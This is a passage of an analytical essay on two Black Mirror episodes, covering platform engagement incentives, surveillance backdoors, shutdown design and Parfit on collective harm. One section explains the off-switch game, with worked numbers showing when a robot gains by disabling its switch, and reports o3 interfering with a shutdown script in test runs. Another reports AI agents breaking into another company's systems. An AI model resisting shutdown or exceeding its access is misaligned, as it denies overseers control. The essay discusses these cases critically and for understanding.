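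Penelope Wu, the chief operating officer, tells Bauer not to make the call, but he makes it anyway. Nobody cuts off his access or takes the phone from him, so his colleagues apparently cannot give him orders, at least about a phone call. The scene doesn't show whether they would obey his orders about the product. He could find out by calling the head of the department and ending the dopamine targets, but the viewer never sees him try. His "nothing I can do" may sum up years of meetings in which he lost the argument, or he may never have raised the issue.

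The viewer also doesn't learn how many shares Bauer owns, who sits on his board or whether anyone has threatened to remove him. "Frontman" suggests that other people make the decisions, and Wu does seem to run the company while Bauer is in the desert. But Bauer chose to go there and be unreachable for ten days, which left the decisions to others. After enough retreats like this, he might well feel like a frontman.

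The password is the only sign that Bauer has influence outside Smithereen. Persona, a separate company, opens a dead user's account because he asks. If he can arrange that in the middle of a crisis, he presumably knows whom to ring about other things. But Persona gives up almost nothing by doing a favour for one grieving mother, and it would give up a great deal by promising to compete less hard for people's time.

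Bauer's remedy is to leave. "I'm quitting Smithereen," he says, in dialogue that Rice Media quotes. If he is as powerless as he claims, his departure will change nothing for users, except perhaps by embarrassing the company. Any power he does have will pass to the people who set the targets, unless he keeps enough votes to choose his successor.

### Zuckerberg's votes and Dorsey's lack of them

Mark Zuckerberg has that many votes. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares. On 1 April 2026 this gave him 60.8% of the total vote, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends shareholders before their annual meeting. By the share counts in the same document, he controls only about 13.5% of the shares.

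Other investors have tried to change this. One version of their proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, would have the board phase out the extra votes within seven years or another period it could justify. A proposal about the share structure lost heavily at the 2026 meeting, with 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Assuming that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by everyone else were in favour.

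A founder in this position cannot say that investors force him to keep people hooked. They can sue, or sell their shares, which would lower the price and annoy employees paid partly in stock, but they cannot replace him. Zuckerberg used this freedom in late 2017, when Facebook began showing fewer viral videos, among other changes, and accepted that people spent less time on the site. His power to change the product did not give him the result he said he wanted from a separate overhaul of the news feed in 2018. Facebook's own researchers found that the feed was becoming angrier.

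Jack Dorsey, whom Bauer resembles more, had no such protection. He co-founded Twitter in 2006, lost the job of chief executive in 2008 and got it back in 2015. Each Twitter share carried one vote, and Dorsey owned about 2% of the shares. Early in 2020 Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for pressing companies to change, built up a stake worth about $1 billion and tried to remove him. It complained, among other things, that he was also running the payments firm Square and planned to spend several months of the year in Africa. They settled in March. Dorsey stayed, and Elliott and another investor, Silver Lake, each received a seat on the board. In February 2021 Twitter told investors it was aiming for at least 315 million daily users by the end of 2023, up from 192 million.

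Dorsey resigned in November 2021. In a December 2022 blog post, he wrote that when the activist investor arrived, he began planning his exit and stopped pushing for his principles, because he saw no hope of achieving them at a public company with no defences. He named the lack of a second class of shares as a key weakness. Earlier in 2022, he had written that his greatest regret was that Twitter became a company.

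Dorsey's evidence helps Bauer less than it seems to. The principles Dorsey had given up on concerned the power of companies and governments over what people post, and had little to do with compulsive use. He also wrote that the failure was his own fault. He had been back in charge, with real power over the product, for more than four years before Elliott came. In July 2018, while Twitter was clearing out fake and suspicious accounts, it reported that its monthly users had fallen by a million and warned that they would fall further. Its shares lost about a fifth of their value in a day. Dorsey kept his job for three more years, so even a founder with 2% of the votes could make investors accept something they disliked, though perhaps not indefinitely.

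Elon Musk then showed how much an owner can change when he has no outside shareholders to fear. He bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, dismissed about half of the staff within days and repeatedly changed the product. The following July he said that advertising revenue had dropped by about half. His record is evidence against the idea that a large platform has a momentum that no owner can stop, although he was not trying to make the site easier to stop using.

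### The rival who keeps going

Bauer has a better excuse if he blames rivals rather than investors, because a founder can hold enough shares to outvote his investors but has no vote in a rival company. In an invented example, Smithereen and Persona compete for 100 minutes of a typical user's day. Each can either keep tuning its app for engagement or ease off.

| | Minutes on Smithereen | Minutes on Persona | Minutes back for the user |
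|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep tuning | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only Smithereen eases off | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Only Persona eases off | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Both ease off | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Suppose Bauer would give up 10 minutes of each user's time if the user got 20 back. That requires both Smithereen and its competitor Persona to make their apps less addictive. If Bauer acts alone, Smithereen loses 25 minutes and the user gets back only 5, because the other 20 go to Persona. Smithereen then sells less advertising, its best engineers leave, and eventually someone less scrupulous than Bauer may buy the weakened company. A conscientious founder could reasonably conclude that he does more good by continuing to compete, because he can then make his own app at least a little less harmful.

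An agreement with Persona would be fragile. Once both companies had stopped tuning, either could go from 40 minutes to 70 by secretly resuming, so each would want a way to check on the other. Competition law might also forbid such a deal between rivals. And if the people running Persona care only about minutes, they have no reason to sign, since they get 50 when both companies tune and 40 when neither does.

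How far real companies are in this trap depends on what users do with their time when one company makes its app less engaging. The table is based on the assumption that most of that time goes to the rival, but one experiment suggests that it may not. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the American midterm elections of 2018. This freed about an hour a day, and the participants also spent less time on other social media. They watched more television and saw more of their friends and family. But these were volunteers paid to stay off one site, and someone who leaves Smithereen because it has become a bit duller may well go to TikTok.

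A large social network also has some room to change, because people stay where their friends are. Meta could afford to lose a lot of revenue too. Its proxy statement reports revenue of $200.97 billion and an operating profit of $83.28 billion for 2025. If it had lost a tenth of that revenue without cutting any costs, its operating profit would still have been about $63 billion. A smaller company with thin profits could afford to lose less, and nobody knows which kind of company Smithereen is.

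Retail offers a closer test of whether harm simply moves to a competitor. In 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes, giving up about $2 billion a year in sales. Smokers could still buy them at other shops. Yet Jennifer Polinski and colleagues, several of whom worked for CVS, found in 2017 that households which had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely than other buyers to stop buying them altogether. Having to go to another shop was enough to put some people off. Changing apps takes less effort than changing shops, so Bauer could not count on an effect of that size, but the harm would not necessarily all move to a rival.

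AI laboratories faced the same problem in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, an industry-wide agreement on pace, and global cooperation. ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed on its own only to the evaluators. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had already stopped some work unilaterally. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved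 a model it had planned to release in October. These companies gave up time in a race they badly want to win, which counts against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But the pauses were partial and followed alarming incidents. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic would no longer promise to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is close to the reasoning in the table.

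A law can solve the problem that a private agreement cannot, because it also binds rivals. Since December 2025 Australia has required the major platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, so none of them loses young users to another by obeying. Bauer could have campaigned for a similar rule in Britain or America. The campaign might have failed, but people would have listened to a well-known founder who compared his own product to a crack pipe.

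### What a willing founder would change

Bauer has readily available ways to address the harm that Chris describes. Smithereen could deliver likes in one batch in the evening, offer daily limits like the ones Allcott and colleagues tested, or hold back notifications while a phone is moving at the speed of a car. Apple added a setting of that last kind to the iPhone in 2017, about two years after the crash in the story. Smithereen would lose some engagement by making these changes, but it would not need new research first.

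Other harms are much harder to fix. The users who answered Dorsey's post about his retreat were complaining about hatred and extremism on the site, and it is not obvious which change to a platform would reduce them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six popular proposals on a simulated network of 500 users, each played by a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots. Each user's profile was based on a real respondent to an American election survey and included details such as age, income, religion and party. At each of 10,000 steps, the simulation picked a user at random, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and strangers' posts were more likely to appear if they were popular. Larooij and Törnberg ran each version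 five times.

The basic version soon developed familiar problems. Users mostly followed people who shared their politics, and only about 8% of links between users crossed political lines. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of the followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

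Larooij and Törnberg then applied each reform in a more extreme form than a company would plausibly adopt, to see how large its effect could be.

| Reform | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Strangers' posts appeared newest first | Attention spread out far more evenly, but partisan users gained influence |
| Playing down dominant voices | Less-reposted posts came first | Attention spread out somewhat |
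| Boosting the other side | Users saw more posts from political opponents | Little change |
| Bridging | Posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning came first | Partisans lost influence and a few more links crossed political lines, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hiding statistics | Users could not see counts of reposts and followers | Little change, except that users followed and reposted more |
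| Hiding biographies | Users could not read a profile before following | Little change |

With a chronological feed, the most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, because popularity no longer made a post more visible. But the most partisan users stood out more, perhaps because extreme posts are more striking in an unfiltered feed. Bridging raised the share of links that crossed political lines from about 8% to 13%. So a founder who most wanted everyone to be heard would choose a different reform from one who most wanted to calm politics down, and each reform would make the other problem a little worse. Users would probably also spend less time on the platform with a chronological feed, since earlier research that Larooij and Törnberg cite found that such feeds often reduce engagement.

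Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may come from the basic design of social media, in which people share what provokes them and those shares determine whom others discover and follow. Their claim that the problems appeared without any recommendation algorithm is too strong, because half of the basic feed favoured popular posts, which is a simple form of recommendation. When they removed this ranking, attention became much less concentrated, so the ranking caused a good part of that problem. The clustering by party remained, so their conclusion is better supported there.

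It is also uncertain how well language models stand in for people. A model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans more faithfully than a real Republican would. Two other language models produced the same broad patterns in the basic version, but they could share that fault. Larooij and Törnberg warn that such models carry biases and are hard to check against real data, and they offer their findings as a starting point. They did not measure whether users would enjoy the reformed networks or stay on them. The simulated users also had no activities outside the network, so the experiment has no bearing on compulsive use.

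Getting people to engage with verified news is a much smaller ambition than repairing political argument, but the results are more encouraging. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, a 2026 paper with a contributor from Meta, describes a larger simulation, with 13,835 users and real Twitter posts, that tested three ways of doing this. All three worked, and moving the news higher in the feed worked best. The researchers compared another of the three, adding more news to the feed, with an experiment on real people and found effects in the same direction. However, clicks on news are still a measure of engagement.

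Researchers use simulations partly because the large platforms have restricted their access to data, which would not be a problem for Bauer. He could give a random tenth of Smithereen's users a chronological feed, or stop notifying them about likes, and ask them six months later whether they were glad of the change. His department already runs tests like this to meet its dopamine targets.

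## How the pollinator drones escape their maker

In "Hated in the Nation", Sjoberg repeatedly tries to regain control of his robot bees, the ADIs, and fails each time, whereas the viewer never sees Bauer try to change Smithereen. Most of the decisions that caused these failures came before the first murder, some made by Granular and others by the government. At several points, somebody knew a fact that might have prevented the massacre.

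### A second job for the bees

The decision to build robot pollinators is the easiest to defend. When Parke says at Granular that it is a shame the ADIs are necessary, an employee replies that the alternative was an environmental catastrophe. Novák points out in *There's no cure for the Internet* that this answer avoids the question of who was responsible for the bees' extinction. Preventing a catastrophe was still a good reason to build the drones.

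An ADI finds flowers without anyone steering it. Its hive works like a 3D printer in which the drones make copies of themselves and then build more hives. This let Granular cover a whole country, but it also left the company with far more drones than anyone could collect by hand.

Real robotic pollinators are far behind the drones in "Hated in the Nation". In January 2025 Kevin Chen's group at MIT described a flying robot lighter than a paperclip that could hover for about 17 minutes, roughly a hundred times longer than earlier robots of its size. In April Robert Wood's group at Harvard gave its RoboBee long jointed legs, modelled on a crane fly's, so that it could land without breaking. In December Chen's group reported that a new controller let its robot fly several times faster and turn ten somersaults in 11 seconds. All these robots drew power through a wire, and external computers steered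 them. Chen said he expected to spend the next three to five years working on batteries, sensors and onboard computing.

The pollination robots that growers have used are much bigger than the ADIs. The Israeli company Arugga, for example, built wheeled machines that drive between rows of greenhouse tomatoes and shake the pollen loose with puffs of air. A self-copying fleet like Granular's is still fiction, but the cameras and facial recognition software that make the ADIs deadly were on sale long before 2016.

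Granular needed billions to build its fleet, which let the government insist on facial recognition. Shaun Li tells the detectives that no government would spend so much because a scientist said so, or to win a few green votes. "They saw an opportunity to get more, they took it," he says, as quoted in Akella's *“There’s a Schizophrenic Worldview”* (2018). Melbourne Law School's reviewer calls this "function creep", the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose. The term slightly understates the government's intent, since the government had settled on the second purpose before it approved the project.

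Surveillance, the drones' second purpose, lets a hijacker do worse harm with them. Someone who hijacked a drone built only to pollinate could keep it away from the crops, or perhaps fly it at whoever was standing in a certain place. To kill one chosen person in a city, he needs a drone that can tell people apart. The government had already paid for that ability, and Scholes only had to direct it at different people.

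Li defends the surveillance by saying it has prevented several mass murders and terrorist attacks, according to TV Tropes' *Black Mirror*, a fan-written guide to the episode. Even if he is telling the truth, the surveillance could lead to far more deaths than it prevents. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that it saves 50 lives a year, and that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a hijacking that kills 387,036 people, as Scholes's does. Hijackings would then kill about 387 people a year on average, nearly eight times as many as the surveillance saves. Deaths and lives saved would be equal only if the yearly chance of such a hijacking were about 1 in 7,700.

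Ministers and Granular's directors could have prevented the massacre at this point by building drones that only pollinated. They could not have known about Scholes, but they knew the drones would fly everywhere and recognise people, so they had enough reason to ask how somebody hostile might use them. Nobody outside the programme could ask this because it was secret.

### How Scholes got in

Scholes knew the ADIs from working at Granular, and Akella observes that his skill exceeds that of the system's creators. Granular could hardly have identified him as a threat from his feelings about the company, since his grievance was against people online, and whatever checks it had did not stop him. A company can still protect itself against an employee it has no reason to suspect by requiring a second person to approve changes and keeping a record of them.

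How he got in is less clear. Early in the investigation, the detectives suspect a remote diagnostic controller, a tool for maintaining the drones. Frame Rated's review blames a government backdoor. The difference matters because any large fleet needs maintenance, and an engineer could have abused the maintenance tools even if the government had never asked for a backdoor.

Government access probably mattered more at the end. Scholes's final list contains phone ID numbers, and to match a phone to its owner's face he would need records that a pollination company has no reason to hold. In the Reactor reviewer's reading, Coulson realised that Granular's system was connected to government records. TV Tropes fairly objects that no Granular employee should have been able to reach the intelligence services' databases, but the security services had wanted a connection to the drones, and Scholes could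 use it to reach government records.

The security services' link to the ADIs is an example of built-in access, a capability designed for an authorised party but which others may come to use. The best-known argument against such access is *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), by fifteen computer scientists and security experts. The paper responded to James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, who both wanted companies to ensure police could read encrypted messages. Comey said he wanted a front door, opened by court order, and that designing access into a product from the start was safer than improvising it later.

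Abelson and colleagues replied that building in access for the police would weaken the security of the rest of the system. Many services now encrypt each conversation with a new key and delete the key afterwards, so an intruder can read only the messages sent while he has access. If the police are to have guaranteed access to old messages, somebody must keep a key that opens them, and a thief who copies that key can read everything it ever protected. An organisation would normally store such a valuable key offline or split it between several people, but those precautions would be too slow for police who want data quickly.

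They also argued that every new feature can interact with others and create flaws, and that a feature people use in secret is harder to test. Both objections apply to the ADIs. The security services wanted to watch secretly through millions of flying cameras, so Granular had to build the connection without the public scrutiny that might have exposed its weaknesses.

### Wiretaps in Athens and America

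An intrusion similar to Scholes's happened in Greece. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people listened to the phone calls of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Abelson and colleagues recount that the intruders used the lawful wiretapping interface in a Vodafone telephone switch. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, who reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007), found that Vodafone Greece had not bought the software for managing lawful wiretaps at the time. An upgrade had added the wiretapping functions, but without the management software Vodafone had no proper record of their use.

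Since 1994, US law has required phone companies to make their networks ready for wiretaps. When the National Security Agency tested switches built to meet such rules, it found security problems in every one.

In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telecoms networks and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed much of this. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. In December CISA advised senior officials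 to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the company carrying a message cannot read it.

Salt Typhoon supports *Keys under doormats* less clearly than Athens does. In August 2025, security agencies from more than a dozen countries reported that hackers like these got in through publicly known flaws in network equipment, which companies could have fixed. The hackers did not need a wiretap system to get in, and phone companies would keep call records even if no law required wiretaps. But the built-in access made the break-in worse by putting a list of the government's targets within reach.

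These cases do not show that built-in access always falls into the wrong hands. Most phone networks have had some form of it for decades, and Abelson and colleagues write of only a "small but troubling number of cases" in which somebody exploited it. The true number may be higher, since a competent eavesdropper leaves few signs. The tapping of the Greek government's phones came to light only when an update to the eavesdroppers' own software stopped some text messages from arriving.

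### Britain's order to Apple

In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into users' encrypted iCloud data worldwide. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a user's iCloud data with keys Apple does not hold. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed, and the law forbade Apple to discuss it.

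Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that month and said it would never build a backdoor. It also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' data.

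Restricting the order to British users answers the American objection that Britain was seeking access to other countries' data. It does less for security, because Apple would still have to build a way in, and other governments could then ask for the same thing. Abelson and colleagues raised this problem ten years earlier by asking whether a British developer whose app had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access too.

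The Apple case shows that a company can refuse, though its customers bear some of the consequences. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to British users' backups and photographs and can hand them over under a warrant. The case is not evidence that such access leaks, because it involves no theft. Apple could also afford a long dispute with a government, whereas Granular needed the government's billions before it could build anything. If Granular's directors had refused the condition, Britain might have had no pollinators.

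### Sjoberg loses the fleet

The police first consult Sjoberg about the drone in Jo Powers's brain. He confirms that it is one of Granular's, and Coulson has him check whether any drone has dropped off the system. He tries to trace the intruder but fails. Everyone still assumes that the hijacker can take only one drone at a time, so hiding Clara Meades in a remote house makes some sense. Then a whole hive disappears from Granular's map. Sjoberg rings Coulson to warn her, but the connection breaks up, and Scholes locks him out of the system.

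The two detectives protecting Meades didn't know that the ADIs could recognise faces, although Li and Sjoberg did. Coulson had mentioned the rumour that the government spied through the bees, but Parke had dismissed it as something people said on the internet. Li's silence after two deaths helped only the people running the programme. TV Tropes argues that he should have told the investigators about it as soon as an ADI turned out to be a murder weapon. They could then at least have covered Meades's face, though that might not have saved her.

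Sjoberg could also have grounded the fleet after the first death, while he still controlled it. The plants would probably have survived a few days without pollination. But few companies would shut down a national service over one unexplained death, and Scholes may already have prepared for an early shutdown.

After Meades dies, the authorities try force. While Pickering, the next target, watches on a live feed, soldiers blow up a hive, and the drones kill them. Pickering asks Li what his plan B is.

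### The shutdown Scholes wanted

The backup plan is to deactivate the drones. A shutdown command works only if it reaches the drones and their software carries it out. Sjoberg can no longer be confident of either, because Scholes has taken over both the drones and the system that sends their commands. The means of regaining control also seems to come from the hard drive in Scholes's hideout, so the police are relying on him for the tool they need to stop him.

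Li knew where the drive had come from, and Parke had told him what she thought it was for. He also had only minutes before the drones came for Pickering. Pressing the button might save Pickering, but it put everyone on a list of hundreds of thousands at risk. Li must have thought he had been right when the drones first went dead, but Granular's screens could show only what the drones reported, so the apparent shutdown was no more trustworthy than the command.

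In 2017 intruders attacked a real shutdown system by planting malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers are meant to stop the plant safely if something goes dangerously wrong. The intruders appear to have made a mistake, because some controllers tripped and stopped the plant, and engineers found the software when they investigated. If the intruders had been more careful, the operators might have learned only in an emergency that the safety system no longer worked.

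The usual defence is to have a way of stopping a machine that doesn't depend on the software that runs it. Granular could have given each drone a separate chip that cut the power unless it received new permission every day, and barred the engineers who wrote the flight software from issuing that permission. Scholes would then have had to defeat two systems instead of one. But the chip would also have grounded healthy drones whenever the signal failed, interrupting the pollination Granular's customers wanted. Only the designers could have added this protection, and they would have had to do it long before Li had to choose.

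### A machine with a reason to resist

The deactivation command starts the massacre because Scholes wrote the software to respond that way, not because the ADIs are trying to stay on. He could have chosen some other signal as the trigger. AI researchers also worry that a shutdown could fail without any tampering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains this worry with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off.

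Russell is one of the four authors of a simple model of the problem, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built around one robot and one human. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but may be unsure what that is. It has an action in mind, worth *U* to her, and three options. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can announce its plan and wait, so that she can switch it off if she dislikes the plan. If π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

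Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. If she chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is still better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. But a robot that is certain its action is worth +2 gains nothing by waiting. If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 1.8, so by its own estimate that robot would do better to disable the switch.

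Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that are suitably unsure of their objectives. But they note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not stop whenever the toddler presses a red button, and that a robot too unsure of what people want is not much use. In their model, the human's decision is the robot's only way to learn more. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, look things up, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

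Tests on real AI systems have been hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that in 7 of 100 runs OpenAI's model o3 interfered with a script meant to shut it down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous because they also required the model to complete a series of tasks. When the two researchers rewrote the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared.

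Making an ADI uncertain about its objective would not have protected it from Scholes, who could have replaced that part of the software along with the rest. The off-switch game also depends on a human who presses the switch for good reasons and a machine that then stops. Li had a good reason, saving Pickering, but the drones did not stop. A better-designed objective would help with a machine that has a reason to resist being switched off, but Granular needed secure hardware and fewer people with access to it.

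### Possession, the swarm and the price of switching off

Akella compares the hijacking to a ghost story in which a spirit enters someone else's body and uses it for revenge. The episode has two such invasions, first when Scholes's code enters the drone and then when the drone enters a victim. Akella also distinguishes between the government watching citizens and citizens watching one another on social media, and argues that Scholes combines these two kinds of surveillance. He takes a name and a photograph from social media and uses the government's facial recognition to find the person.

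The most useful point in this reading is that control of the ADI was already contested before Scholes took it over. Granular ran the drone, and the government had, in Akella's word, "colonized" it. The comparison with ghosts explains less, because it makes the takeover sound uncanny when somebody at Granular or in the government had agreed to each feature that Scholes used.

Novák is more interested in how the swarm looks. Philosophers use "sublime" for the mixture of awe and terror that people feel before something too vast to take in, such as a storm at sea. In this episode, people have destroyed part of nature and replaced it with machines, which now inspire that feeling instead. Novák calls this "displaced ecological sublimity". Viewers can feel it when the swarm darkens the sky above the safe house because they are watching from a distance, while Parke and Coulson are too close to feel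 anything but terror.

Novák also argues that a swarm by definition has no central control, and that trying to impose some left the ADIs open to hacking. This is partly right, since Scholes did need a channel through which one person could command many drones. But without one, Sjoberg could not have repaired a faulty drone or called back a dangerous one, so Granular had good reasons unrelated to spying to want such a channel.

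According to Novák, nobody can turn the ADIs off because the ecosystem would collapse at once. Judging by Li's order, "at once" is probably too strong, since flowers can go unpollinated for an afternoon, though not for a whole season. Akella notices that the drones, once everywhere, are no longer seen after the massacre, and suspects that an environmental catastrophe follows. Akella recommends that people who build such technology accept limits on it, guided by a love of the natural world. Granular could also have accepted a more practical limit by maintaining enough other pollination for the country to get through a year without the drones.

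## The hashtag users: harm added up from small acts

Scholes had the drones and the government's facial recognition and could have chosen every victim himself, but he let the public choose through what his video calls the Game of Consequences. A #DeathTo post therefore counts as a vote, even if it reads like an insult.

Few of the players believed their wishes would come true, as Paste's *"Hated in the Nation" Is Black Mirror's Successful Stab at Sci-Fi Crime Drama* notes. People had been wishing death on strangers online for years without effect, and writing such a post felt no different once Scholes started counting.

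Liza Bahar, the teacher who sent the cake, is the hashtag user the viewer gets to know best. The icing read "fucking bitch", but she denies wishing Jo Powers any violence. When the police call, she asks whether they are going to tell off the others who chipped in. "I didn't do anything!" she says, and Parke, in the dialogue teochewthunder quotes, tells her to start a thread about it. Bahar has a point, since she was one of many people who paid for the cake and one of many who used the hashtag. But each of the others could say the same, even though Powers received the cake and later died.

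Scholes wants people to face the consequences of what they say, yet for most of the episode his game kills the people being abused. The manifesto annoyed one viewer on MetaFilter because the system seemed to punish the wrong people, until the twist explained it. While the players were choosing targets for Scholes, he was putting them on a list of his own.

### Dividing three deaths by 387,036

Powers, Tusk and Clara Meades die in the game before the final day. If everyone on Scholes's list shares responsibility for those deaths equally, each user is responsible for about 1/129,000 of a death. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, each user's share is 2 hours and 43 minutes of lost life.

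This calculation is crude because many people on the list named somebody else, or joined in after Meades was dead, so the people who chose these three victims should have larger shares. But even if only 5,000 people named Meades, each share of her death is tiny, and each of them can truthfully say that she would have died even without their post. James Fanciullo describes the general problem in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*: if no one person's act makes a difference, its effects seem to give nobody a reason to hold back, so everyone goes ahead and the bad outcome happens.

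In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that it is a mistake to divide an outcome into shares. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people are ready to stand on a platform, which is enough to raise the lift and save all the miners. I could join them as a fifth or go elsewhere and save ten people on my own. If I join, the ten die and the miners gain nothing, because they would have lived without me. Yet dividing the outcome into shares would favour joining, since my share would be a fifth of the hundred lives, or twenty. Parfit concludes that I should instead compare what happens if I act with what happens if I don't.

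That comparison seems to excuse Meades's voters completely. If she has 5,000 posts against her at five o'clock and the next person has 3,000, she would still die if any one post were removed. Parfit answers this with a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that neither gunman did wrong. Parfit says an act that harms nobody on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

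Parfit decides who belongs to the set by finding the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example, 2,001 of Meades's voters would have had to hold back. Any 2,001 of them would do, so there is no single smallest group, a complication Parfit recognises in another of his rescue cases. But if those 2,001 people hold back, the person in second place dies instead, a problem that doesn't arise in his gunmen case. For everyone to live, presumably every player in the country would have to stop, since a single post would put somebody at the top.

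This makes the game different from an ordinary election too. Parfit defends voting by multiplying a tiny chance by a very large benefit. If one American vote has a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, then voting is worthwhile as long as the average benefit is more than half the burden of going to vote. The same arithmetic hardly counts against a #DeathTo post, because the post has only a small chance of deciding the result, and if it does, one person dies instead of another. Anyone who wants to condemn the post for its effects on who dies has to consider what the players do together.

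### Parfit's torturers and what the players knew

Parfit's best-known case of this kind involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and says that each acts just as wrongly as he used to.

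Parfit gives two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to a thousand people's pain and causes a great deal of suffering in total. To show that such small amounts must count, he describes wounded men in a desert sharing water from a cart. If a sip too small to notice could never ease a man's thirst, then 900 such sips couldn't either, and a man who drank a full pint would be as badly off as one who drank a tenth of it. The other explanation relies only on what the torturers do together, so it works even for a reader who thinks unnoticed pain is no pain. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that such acts can be wrong but finds his main arguments for this highly questionable.

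The torturers match the abuse in the episode more closely than the voting. Powers receives so many messages that one more hardly changes her day, though together they make it miserable. Tess Wallander tried to kill herself after similar abuse, with no drones involved. Bahar knew her cake added to abuse from many others, because she could see their attacks and some of them had helped her pay for it.

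Under Parfit's principle, people are wrong to join in only if each knows the facts and believes that enough others will act the same way. The torturers know what their buttons do. Bahar knew roughly what the cake would do, but she did not know that using the hashtag helped choose who would die. On Parfit's account she was therefore wrong to join in the abuse, but not in the way that someone who knowingly voted for a death would be.

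Four years later Parfit changed his mind about part of this. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He argued that what a person ought to do depends on what they have reason to believe at the time. If I have every reason to think an act will save your life, but it kills you, I did the right thing in the sense that matters for blame. He also insisted that only individuals can deserve blame, so a group cannot be guilty if every member is blameless.

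The verdict on Bahar is much the same under both versions. The later view has more difficulty explaining why it is wrong to post when you know the game is real. On that view, the wrong must lie in the expected effects of your own post, which are mostly a small chance of swapping one victim for another. A defender could add, correctly, that each post also advertises the game and brings in more players, but this seems a weak account of what is wrong with voting for a stranger's death. The 1984 version handles the case better.

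### Feinberg's swimmers, robbers and passengers

In *Collective Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1968) starts with the ordinary case of one person and one harm. A person is responsible if they caused or contributed to the harm, their conduct was at fault, and the faulty part of that conduct led to the harm. Bahar contributed in a small way, and her post was cruel, but its cruelty is only weakly linked to Powers's death. Scholes's software counted hashtags, so a kind post with the same hashtag would have contributed just as much.

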